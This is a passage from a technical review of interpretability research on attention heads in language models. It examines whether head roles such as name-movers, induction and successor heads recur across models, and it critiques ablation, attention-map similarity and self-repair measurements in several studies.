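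The successor results are much weaker. In Pythia, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the 38-point drop from removing the candidates is unremarkable. OLMo's candidates are all in the first layer, where removing random heads is nearly as harmful. Xu also describes Pythia as using both successor heads and previous-token heads for this task, since removing the previous-token set lowers accuracy by 28 points. But the top successor candidate, head 3.5, gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. It is also the model's strongest previous-token head, so the two sets overlap and the two drops are not separate evidence.

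No task has the same primary set of heads in all three models. Xu also concludes that no two of the 12 combinations have the same primary set with a similar effect, which is a little too strong. On variable binding, previous-token heads are the primary set in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

Ablating previous-token heads lowers OLMoE's accuracy the most on three of its four tasks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, and based on this result Xu proposes that such models build more complex tasks on top of previous-token heads. The evidence comes from only this one model, and not all of it is strong. On greater-than, accuracy fell 6.0 points without the previous-token heads and 4.6 without the task-specific heads, a difference of about seven prompts out of 500. Ablating the task-specific heads had a slightly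 larger effect on the logit difference, even though there were only five of them and eight previous-token heads. On the successor task, the previous-token set includes at least one first-layer head, so part of the 58-point drop may be damage to basic input processing. Variable binding gives the best support, with a drop of 37.6 points compared with 9.2 for the task-specific heads. Xu names Mixtral and DBRX, two larger mixture-of-experts models, as the next ones to test.

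### Five outcomes for a set of candidates

To describe these results, Xu sorts them into five categories:

| Outcome | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect on the task in that model, and at least three times that of random heads | Name-movers on IOI in OLMoE |
| Secondary cause | Usually a drop of 10 points or more, and at least three times that of random heads, but another set has a larger effect | S-inhibition heads on IOI in Pythia |
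| Correlate | The heads show the pattern, but removing them does little because the answer is already present | Name-movers on IOI in Pythia |
| Interferer | Removing the heads helps, both as a group and one at a time | Task-specific heads on variable binding in Pythia |
| Null | The effect is within about one standard deviation of that of random heads | Task-specific heads on the successor task in OLMoE |

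The categories are useful because a search usually ends with a yes or no, which hides the difference between heads that do nothing and heads that do harm. But Xu does not apply the thresholds consistently, and lists the name-movers in OLMo as secondary causes even though their ratio is only 1.8. Calling heads "correlates" also requires evidence that the answer is already present. Ablating the candidates can't provide that evidence, and without it a correlate looks the same as a null.

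### Heads whose removal improves the answer

Variable binding in Pythia is the only unambiguous case of interference. Given "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Alice lives in", the model should answer "Paris". The five candidate heads give roughly 30% to 40% of their attention to the right city, but also 20% to 34% to the wrong one. Removing all five raises accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one raises it by 13 to 23 points. The intact model ranks the right city above the wrong one in only 73.2% of prompts, so accuracy could not have reached 86.4% unless the ablation also improved that ranking.

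Xu attributes this result to attention sinks. Four of the five candidates score highest as first-token heads, and Xu suggests that what they write from the first token competes with the real computation. With first-token heads excluded, removing the next five candidates lowers accuracy by 16.2 points, so the filter seems to recover heads that help.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of the evidence. The fifth candidate, head 7.2, is an induction head by Xu's labels, and removing it alone also improves accuracy by at least 13 points. Mean ablation, which Xu says this study used, is another problem for the explanation. If a sink writes much the same thing on every prompt, replacing its output with the average changes little and leaves the supposed interference in place. Zero ablation, which Xu's companion paper on the method uses, would remove the interference, so the explanation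 makes more sense if this experiment used it too. A simpler possibility is that heads dividing their attention almost evenly between two cities promote both, including the wrong one.

The filter also fails in the other models. In OLMo, all five candidates are first-token heads, yet removing them together lowers accuracy by 26.6 points. Removing them one at a time shows that three help with the task (accuracy falls by 6, 10 and 17 points), one has almost no effect, and one, head 12.9, hurts (accuracy rises by 13 points). Removing the replacements that the filter selects has no effect. In OLMoE, removing the filtered set improves accuracy by three points. A head can evidently be an attention sink on most text and still help with a particular task. Xu therefore recommends removing candidates one at a time as well as together, which would reveal a mixed group like OLMo's in any model.

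Heads 8.7 and 12.1, two of the candidates that interfere with variable binding in Pythia, are also among its five S-inhibition candidates for IOI. Removing all five lowers performance on IOI by 33 points. Xu does not report removing these two heads individually on IOI, so their share of that drop is unknown. If they do contribute, they help Pythia with IOI but interfere with its variable binding.

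### How much weight can the study bear?

Xu tested one finished version of each model. The responsible heads varied so much between Xu's six small models that a retrained Pythia 1B would probably use different heads for IOI, and it might also rely on a different class of head. Xu acknowledges that the study cannot test this, so differences between the three models may reflect chance in training as well as architecture or data.

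Each screen also takes five heads whatever their scores, which is 3.9% of the heads in Pythia and 2.0% in the other two models. The name-mover screen sets no minimum for attention to "Mary", so a head could rank high with 2% of its attention on "Mary" and almost none on "John". If a model has a dozen name-movers, the others may compensate when the top five are removed, which would make the removal look harmless.

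No duplicate-token screen was run on IOI, although duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small feed the S-inhibition heads just as the induction heads do. In another companion paper, Xu reports that OLMoE's head 3.15 attended to earlier copies of the current token throughout training and never showed the induction pattern. Removing it lowered accuracy on the artificial induction task by 3.2 points, from a baseline of only 4.8%, compared with 0.5 points for random heads from the same layer. If such heads also take part in IOI, they could explain why removing induction heads had so little effect in all three models.

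Some random controls are also missing. Xu says that every combination of task and model has a control with ten draws, but the published results include no such control for variable binding. The random-head figures for that task appear to rest on single draws.

The most important missing test is one on OpenAI's original GPT-2 small. Xu reports that "GPT-2 124M" fails IOI, with the right name as the top prediction in 13% of prompts and above the wrong name in 57%, and concludes that small models can't serve as a check. But the original, which has the same architecture, almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one, and so do the five retrained models in He and colleagues' study. Xu's companion paper explains the discrepancy. The "GPT-2 124M" in that paper comes from nanoGPT, a public project for training small models, and was trained on a 10-billion-token collection of web text called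 FineWeb. It is the retrained copy whose induction heads appeared in earlier sections, and almost certainly the model Xu tested on IOI.

Running the four screens on OpenAI's GPT-2 small would test whether they can recover a circuit that researchers already know. They might fail, because the name-mover screen could easily select the two negative name-movers along with the three real ones, and removing all five might change the answer very little. If so, GPT-2 small's name-movers would also count as a correlate under Xu's method, and the result for Pythia would be much weaker evidence that the two models solve IOI differently.

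These problems leave open whether the three models use different mechanisms for IOI, because better screens might find similar heads in all of them. They do much less to weaken the evidence against searching by attention pattern, since anyone who trusted the top five from these screens would have been wrong about half the time.

### Number comparison in six larger models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Four are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two are Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. The models answer prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:" with "Yes" or "No", and each is right at least 98% of the time.

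The researchers selected heads by their effect on the model's answer. They ran each model on a prompt with the two numbers swapped, replaced one head's output with its output from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original answer this restored. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means complete recovery. The table gives the three highest-scoring heads in each model.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
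|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1: 0.32 | 17.11: 0.28 | 15.9: 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5: 0.37 | 24.7: 0.20 | 24.0: 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5: 0.33 | 23.0: 0.17 | 27.8: 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15: 0.22 | 20.1: 0.13 | 18.4: 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4: 0.23 | 13.21: 0.09 | 31.3: 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8: 0.08 | 38.14: 0.07 | 31.3: 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads produce the "greater than" signal, while in Llama and Gemma many heads contribute to it. The scores support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama, where the gap between the top two heads is larger than in Qwen2.5-7B.

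The case for Llama depends on a second test, in which the researchers reduced the residual stream at the last token to the two directions along which it varies most and checked whether "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups. In the Qwen models, the groups separated only after the layer with the important heads. In Llama they were already separate at layer 13, two layers before its top head, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, well before layer 25. The top heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to strengthen an answer that is already present.

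Two directions can miss a weaker signal, so the comparison may not begin at the Qwen heads either. In Qwen2.5-3B, path patching showed that an earlier head, 20.12, supplies information to both of the important heads in layer 24. Still, the top heads sit at similar depths in all four Qwen models, between 61% and 67% of the way up, even though the models have 28 or 36 layers and come from two generations. Xu's experiment could not have detected such agreement within a family because it included only one model from each.

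This makes transferring a circuit within a family look more promising than between families. But it doesn't show that a search by attention pattern would succeed even within Qwen, because Bhardia and colleagues do not report where the important heads attend.

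## Does comparing whole attention maps find better matches?

The scores covered so far each use a few chosen cells of a head's attention pattern, such as the one for the previous token. Researchers can instead compare two heads' entire attention maps and treat the closest pair as a match. This method doesn't require a named pattern, so it could find counterparts for heads whose behaviour no one has described. But it makes high scores much easier to get, and the studies that have tried it give little evidence that the matched heads perform the same function.

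### Matching by cosine similarity

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) paired each head with the most similar head elsewhere, using three measures of similarity. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Models with the same configuration differed only in their random seed. Two configurations use the GPT-2 small architecture, and the other 24 cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two training algorithms. They trained each of the 24 smaller configurations 50 times and each GPT-2 configuration 5 times, for a total of 1,210 models.

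For each configuration, they chose one model as the anchor and matched its heads to those of the other models as follows:

1. Run the anchor and a second model on the same 100 prompts, and save every head's attention map.
2. For each prompt, write the two heads' maps out as lists of numbers, A and B, and compute their cosine similarity:

   similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

3. Average the similarity over the prompts.
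4. Do this for every head in the same layer of the second model, and keep only the highest average.
5. Repeat with each of the other models, and average the highest scores. The result is the head's stability.

A · B is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of A · A. Suppose an anchor head's average similarities are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.40 with the three heads in the same layer of a second model, and 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30 with the three in that layer of a third model. Its best matches score 0.85 and 0.75, so its stability is their average, 0.80.

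Searching only the same layer could miss a match. In Xu's six retrained models, for example, the heads for one task were not always at a similar depth. Bali and colleagues therefore also searched every layer. The scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, and most of the best matches were still at a similar depth.

### Why high scores are easy to get

Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to "Mary", while another gives 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to "John". For that row of their attention maps, the cosine similarity is

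(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99

The two heads attend to different names, but this lowers the score by only about 0.01. Without the first token, their similarity would be zero. A score of 0.99 may therefore show only that both heads have an attention sink. *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models* (2024) also found several pairs of heads within a single model with a similarity of nearly 0.99.

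A match between two sinks is usually weak evidence of what either head does. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time and found that removing those with the most attention on the first token had very little effect on a general knowledge test. But researchers can't discard all of these heads, because some matter for a particular task, as head 11.14 of Pythia 410M does for induction.

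Another problem is that step 4 always returns a head, even if nothing in the second model resembles the original. Several heads can also share the same match. Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025), in *IAM*, paired each of the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B with the most similar map from the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. One map from the small model was the usual best match for more than 1,200 heads, so at most one of those pairings could be an exclusive match.

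Forcing heads into a fixed correspondence doesn't necessarily help. *LEMON* compares Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on an attention feature linked to false statements. The feature had a correlation of 0.04 between heads with the same label. Relabelling the heads to line them up before training a detector on them worked less well than using a detector that ignores the order of heads.

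Some of the similarity between maps also comes from the text. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much attention each token receives from all heads combined, weighted by how much the heads write from it. They tested 67 models and removed the effect of position. Each model's result then had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document, but only 0.02 on a different document. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), which studied 12 models, similarly reports that an image classifier trained on some models' combined attention maps could often recognise which text another model was reading.

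Models differ much more in how they divide the attention among heads. Maiorca and colleagues calculated each head's share of the total and grouped the heads by depth. These shares had a correlation of only 0.37 between models with different architectures, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the documents in the same model. Two heads may therefore have similar maps because certain words in the text attract attention in nearly every model. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare the best match's score with the scores of arbitrary heads on the same text.

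### Middle layers and weight decay

Bali and colleagues found that stability was lowest in the middle layers. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, it averaged about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small are in this range, so matching by whole maps may be least reliable for heads like these, where it would be most useful.

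However, the dip has two possible explanations. Heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did. If all the heads in a layer look alike, each will have a close match in any retrained model. A stability of 1.0 in the first layer could therefore mean that every head reappears after retraining, or that the measure can't distinguish those heads. Bali and colleagues don't report how the best match compares with the other candidates in the second model, which would help decide between these explanations.

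Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop comes from prompt length itself. If one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, their maps have a similarity of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token one. Each head behaves the same way on both prompts, but the shorter one has fewer tokens over which their attention can differ.

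Half of the configurations used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and half used AdamW, which also pulls the weights steadily towards zero (weight decay). Weight decay raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but made little difference in shallow models with MLPs. The models usually predicted text about equally well with either algorithm.

Bali and colleagues suggest that large weights make heads less consistent between training runs. In 25 of the 26 configurations, layers with larger query weights were less stable, though eight of the configurations have only two layers, so the correlation between weight size and stability could only be 1 or −1. But smaller query weights also tend to make attention scores smaller, which makes the softmax spread attention more evenly. Evenly spread maps resemble one another whatever the heads do. Weight decay may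 therefore raise the similarity scores of all pairs of heads without making the best match any more meaningful.

### Do well-matched heads matter more?

To test whether stable heads are also important, Bali and colleagues zero-ablated each head of the anchor model in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. Within each layer, the correlation between a head's stability and the increase in prediction error was small and noisy. It tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that removing less stable heads did more harm there. They conclude that the most important heads may be the hardest to find again in a retrained model.

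The evidence is weak because, in a layer with 8 heads, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results give no reason to expect well-matched heads to be important, but they don't firmly show the opposite.

The experiment also doesn't test whether matched heads do the same job, because it ablated heads only in the anchor. A direct test would take a head with a known role, such as a name-mover, find its best match in a retrained model and ablate each head in its own model. If the two heads do the same job, ablating either one should hurt performance on the same task.

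Zhao and colleagues tested their matches by intervention, although their aim was to make large models more efficient to run. They replaced attention maps in Qwen2-72B with the most similar maps from a smaller model and left the large model's OV circuits in place. Using maps from Qwen2-0.5B in the second half of the layers raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.14 to 2.58. Choosing the maps by Pearson correlation instead raised it to 4.98, so the choice of map clearly matters.

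But similarity didn't reliably predict which maps were safe to replace. The closest matches were in the first half of the large model, apart from the first two layers, yet replacing maps in the last layers did less harm than replacing the most similar ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that early errors accumulate through later layers, so replacing an early map with a close match can do more damage than replacing a late map with a looser one.

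Matches were also much closer within a model family. The average similarity was 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, compared with 0.568 between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2-72B. The second comparison used a smaller source model and required aligning two tokenizers, so the difference in family may not explain the whole gap.

### Two templates in 17 models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared heads by the shape of their attention on a single task and then removed the heads that matched. The task is to continue an abstract sequence such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The prompts use words instead of letters and begin with three solved examples. The researchers had recordings of brain activity from people doing a version of this task and wanted to know whether the heads that most resembled those recordings also contributed to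 the model's performance.

The comparison began with the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B, grouped by where each head attends from the last token of the prompt. Seven heads attended more to repeated items, and nine attended more to the item that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Averaging the attention within each of these two groups gave two templates, called "repetition" and "novelty".

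To compare another head with the templates, Pinier and colleagues:

1. averaged its attention to each of the seven items, separately for each of eight sequence patterns;
2. divided by the total attention to the seven items, so that the values for each pattern add up to one;
3. subtracted the head's average for each position, to remove any general preference for early or late items;
4. calculated the correlation between the resulting 56 numbers and the template.

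A correlation of at least 0.5 counted as a match. Step 2 avoids the sink problem, because attention to the first token of the prompt no longer counts. But it discards the total attention the head gives to the sequence, so a head that puts 2% of its attention there can match as well as one that puts 90%.

Both templates had matches across the 17 models, which have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. On average, 46.7% of all heads matched the novelty template and 17.5% matched the repetition template. Because nearly half of the heads matched the novelty template, a match does little to distinguish one head from another. Grouping each model's 20 most brain-like heads afresh, without the templates, gave stronger evidence that the patterns recur. It produced a novelty-like group in all 17 models and a repetition-like group in 13.

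Pinier and colleagues then zero-ablated heads from the closest match to the weakest and compared the loss of accuracy with the average for five random orderings. They did the same with heads ranked by other scores. The table shows the largest amount by which each ranking's average loss exceeded that of random removal.

| Heads ranked by | Largest extra loss, in points | Share of heads removed at that point |
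|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the answer (function-vector heads) | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| How well the output represents the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition template | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty template | 0.3 at most | – |

As expected, removing the heads ranked highest by effect did the most damage, but removing the closest novelty matches was mostly less harmful than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. On eight further tests in that model, including retrieval and synthetic induction, removing novelty heads did less damage than a typical random removal in seven and was within the random range in the eighth.

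Novelty heads attend to the item that appears only once in a sequence. In five of the eight sequence patterns, that item is also the right answer, so these heads attend where a useful head should. Function-vector heads favour the same item in those five patterns, but removing them does far more damage than removing novelty heads. We therefore can't tell the two kinds apart by where they attend on this task.

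### What changes when the controls match by layer

Pinier and colleagues didn't match their random heads by layer, which makes the comparison with random removal less certain. A smaller experiment in Llama-3.1-70B, which they ran for a different purpose, suggests that layers matter a great deal. They removed the 130 closest repetition matches, which are in layers 16 to 35 of 80, and compared them with heads from similar layers:

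| Heads removed | Number | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Closest repetition matches | 130 | 5.5 |
| Novelty matches from similar layers | 130 | 15.0 |
| Random heads matching neither template | 25 | 3.8 on average |

In this experiment, the novelty heads mattered more than the repetition heads. Removing 130 of them also reduced accuracy more than removing the top 800 by rank had. The 130 heads had to pass the 0.5 threshold but weren't the closest matches in the model, so a head's position seems to matter more than how well it fits the template. The top-ranked novelty heads may be harmless largely because of the layers they are in.

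The third row also weakens the case for repetition heads. Pinier and colleagues sized the random sets to do about equal damage, and needed only 25 heads to match the effect of 130 repetition heads. The 25 random heads did more damage when measured by the fall in the right answer's log-probability. Repetition heads therefore seem to contribute less per head than neighbouring heads that fit neither template. Their 11.2-point excess over random removal could come from their layers or from the heads' own contribution.

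Templates are still a poor way to find important heads, because with either kind of control, how closely a head fit a template poorly predicted how much removing it would reduce the model's performance.

### Learning from attention maps

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find recurring patterns instead of comparing maps directly. Their system, AP-MAE, treats each attention map as an image and is trained to fill in a hidden half, so it learns what attention maps usually look like. They trained it on 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

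AP-MAE uses the logarithm of every attention weight because a few tokens receive most of the attention. On this scale, the gap between 0.1 and 0.001 is about twice as large as the gap between 0.9 and 0.1, so differences outside those few tokens count for much more than they do in cosine similarity. Without this step, AP-MAE couldn't reconstruct the hidden parts of the attention maps properly. With it, a version trained on one StarCoder2 model also worked on the other two, although its error was 7% to 40% higher than that of versions trained on those models.

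Katzy and colleagues then grouped each head's maps into clusters and trained a classifier to predict, from the clusters alone, whether the model's next token would be right. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and 60% on several tasks, such as completing an identifier, and just over 70% when the largest model was predicting the end of a line.

They tested these signals by zeroing the heads with the most influence on the classifier. For each task, they used 1,000 completions the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. Removing a few heads improved the results, with a best net gain of 271 right answers, or 13.6% of the 2,000, for the largest model on line endings. Removing more heads suddenly made every originally right answer wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened on one task after as few as 100 removals. Results declined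 much more gradually when they removed random heads or heads with little influence on the classifier.

This is better evidence of causal importance than a high cosine similarity, because the selected heads behaved differently from both sets of controls. The improvement is harder to interpret, partly because the model had got half of the test cases wrong. The net gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use if the model is usually right. Removing heads also helped whether their patterns signalled a right or a wrong answer, so the classifier can identify influential heads without showing whether they help or harm the model.

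AP-MAE also selects heads using information about which answers were right, so its success doesn't show that attention maps alone are enough. It doesn't yet match heads between models, because Katzy and colleagues clustered each head's maps separately. A cluster for one head therefore has no defined counterpart among another head's clusters, even in the same model. Clustering maps from several models together would provide candidate matches, which researchers could test by ablating the heads in each model.

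## Why can a head show the pattern without doing the job?

Many of the heads that Xu and Pinier and colleagues selected attended where a useful head should, yet removing them did little harm or even helped. Such a head may lower the score of the token it attends to, or its role may differ from one kind of input to another. Other heads may make up for its loss, or the answer may already be in the residual stream when the head acts. An ordinary ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so each needs a further test.

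### Attending to a name but lowering its score

GPT-2 small's two negative name-movers attend mostly to "Mary" and lower its logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour is called copy suppression, and Tigges and colleagues later looked for it in Pythia.

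McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test its two circuits separately. For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, that token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. For the QK circuit, they gave the head a query representing a predicted token instead of the current one. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query matched that same token most strongly. The head therefore finds earlier words that the model is about to repeat and makes them less likely. When the researchers removed everything else the head does on ordinary text, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

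Head 10.7 could be mistaken for an induction head as well as a name-mover. It has a high induction score, but on repeated random tokens it lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would raise, more than any other head in the model does. It also lowers the logit of the right answer on IOI, but it isn't harmful overall, because it reduces the model's loss on ordinary text. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident.

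Pythia-160M has similar heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists head classes from an earlier analysis of that model. Head 9.1 is a negative name-mover in that list, but it has the same attention pattern as the name-movers. The paper also lists 9.5 as a head that lowers the wrong name's score, although Merullo and colleagues treated it as a name-mover in *Talking Heads*. Measuring what 9.5 writes when it attends to each name should show which label fits.

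Researchers test for a reversed sign by calculating a head's direct contribution, which is how much its output at the last token, taken alone, raises or lowers the right answer's logit. On IOI, this contribution is positive for a name-mover and negative for head 10.7. The copying score also separates the two.

Evidence from training also suggests that attention captures only part of what makes an induction head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training examples did most to strengthen particular heads in small Pythia models. When they repeated those examples during training, the heads developed sooner. Their main ranking used the whole head, measuring how much its output raised the logit of the token to be copied. Examples selected using only the head's attention had less effect.

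This is indirect evidence, because it concerns which examples build a head rather than whether a finished head works. Another result in the same study favours attention scores. Chen and colleagues followed one induction head in Pythia-14M through training and measured how much zeroing it lowered the right token's logit. This effect rose with the head's induction score, and changes to the training data affected both in the same way. However, they chose this head because it was the model's main induction head, so the result shows that attention and function can develop together in a real induction head, but not that a high score is enough to identify one.

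### When other heads make up for the loss

In the intact GPT-2 small, the three name-movers have the largest positive direct effects on the answer. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This small drop understates the name-movers' role, because other heads started writing the right name to the output after the removal. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name-movers".

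McDougall and colleagues measured where the compensation comes from. For each component after the name-movers, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal:

share of compensation = change in its contribution ÷ total change for all later components

The two negative name-movers account for 39%. Without the name-movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to that name less and lower its logit less. Backup heads attend less to a name while the name-movers are copying it, so removing the name-movers makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it.

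Suppose a name-mover contributes 3 to the logit difference, a negative head −2 and a backup head 0, for a total of 1. Removing the name-mover changes the negative head's contribution to −0.8 and the backup head's to 1.5, for a total of 0.7. The logit difference falls by only 0.3, although the name-mover contributed 3, because the other two heads make up 2.7. The negative head accounts for 1.2 of that 2.7, or 44%.

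Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them, causes backup heads. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer made another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

Compensation also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and calculated:

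self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

In one example, a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

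Part of the effect has nothing to do with backup heads and comes from the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. For a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, whose attention and MLP run in parallel, the result is:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct contribution

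Here r is the factor by which the amplification increases. With an original logit of 10, a direct contribution of 0.5 and an r of 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% increase therefore hides more than a third of the head's contribution. The logit difference is less sensitive because the rescaling affects the logits of both names. If the difference is 4, the same rescaling restores only 0.08, compared with 0.2 for the single logit.

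Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They separately report that rescaling accounts for at most 30% of self-repair as a whole. Some of the remaining self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally oppose the head's output and do so less once that output is gone. They examined one head in Llama-7B on the tokens where it contributed most, and in over 40% of these cases a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution.

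### Induction heads that add up

Heads can also make up for the loss of another head without changing what they do. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer model without MLPs or dropout. Each input shows two labeled images, then one of the images again, and the model must give its label. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction-like attention, and the model was right 99.99% of the time.

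Singh and colleagues found that removing any single head except the strongest made almost no difference, while removing the strongest lowered accuracy to about 98%. When they removed every second-layer head except the strongest, accuracy was again about 98%. The seven weaker heads together could therefore do nearly as well as the strongest one alone.

Each head's accuracy when tested alone was closely related to how much more it attended to the right label than to the wrong one. The attention score was therefore a good guide to what a head could do in this model, whereas removing one head at a time would have suggested that seven of the eight did nothing. Previous-token heads also overlapped in function. Each of the three in the first layer was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy.

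Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that other components don't make up for missing induction and previous-token heads. That could help explain why ablation works better for induction heads than for name-mover heads. But the heads Singh and colleagues studied show that a model can tolerate losing an induction head even if no other head changes its behaviour, because several heads were already doing the same job.

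### Testing for hidden contributions

An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't prove that a head has no role. One solution is to remove the head together with those that might replace it. To check each head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues removed a set of other heads, usually the rest of its class, and then measured how much the logit difference changed when they also removed the head itself. For every head, the change was at least 1% of the original logit difference. A large drop from removing a group still needs to be compared with the drop from removing a matched random group.

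Keeping only one candidate head from a class, as Singh and colleagues did, shows what that head can do by itself but not how much it contributes when the others are working. It therefore complements group ablation.

Measuring a head's direct contribution avoids the problem of compensation because the model stays intact. However, it misses heads that act through other heads, which researchers need path patching to detect. Rushing and Nanda also recommend path patching to limit self-repair, along with holding the rescaling fixed and avoiding zero ablation.

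Direct contribution can also overstate a head's lasting effect, because later layers may cancel some of what it writes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the output of the one before, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, whereas unrelated outputs would give a value near zero. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed in response.

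Removing a head in these models could therefore also remove part of the correction, which would look like self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this behaviour in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the compensation measured in GPT-2 small may not predict how newer models compensate. But they measured whole layers, so their results don't show how much of a single head's output the next layer cancels.

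### When a head's role depends on the input

Changing the words in a prompt can make a circuit look different even when the task stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains six random words, ten others and then the first five again, and the model must predict the sixth. The researchers used four sets of words, ranging from rare to common, and a mixed set. They searched for a circuit three times with each set, drawing new words each time.

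Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words and tended to be larger. Repeated searches with the same set of words also gave different circuits. Someone who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The study's main result suggests that the computation stays the same across sets of words. Connections specific to one set also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A head with different connections in two of these circuits may therefore have the same role in both. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference.

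On IOI, by contrast, changing the input can reverse a head's effect on the answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the IOI prompt. Both names now appear twice, so removing repeated names would leave no answer. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. The table gives the logit difference for the full model and for Wang and colleagues' circuit alone.

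| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

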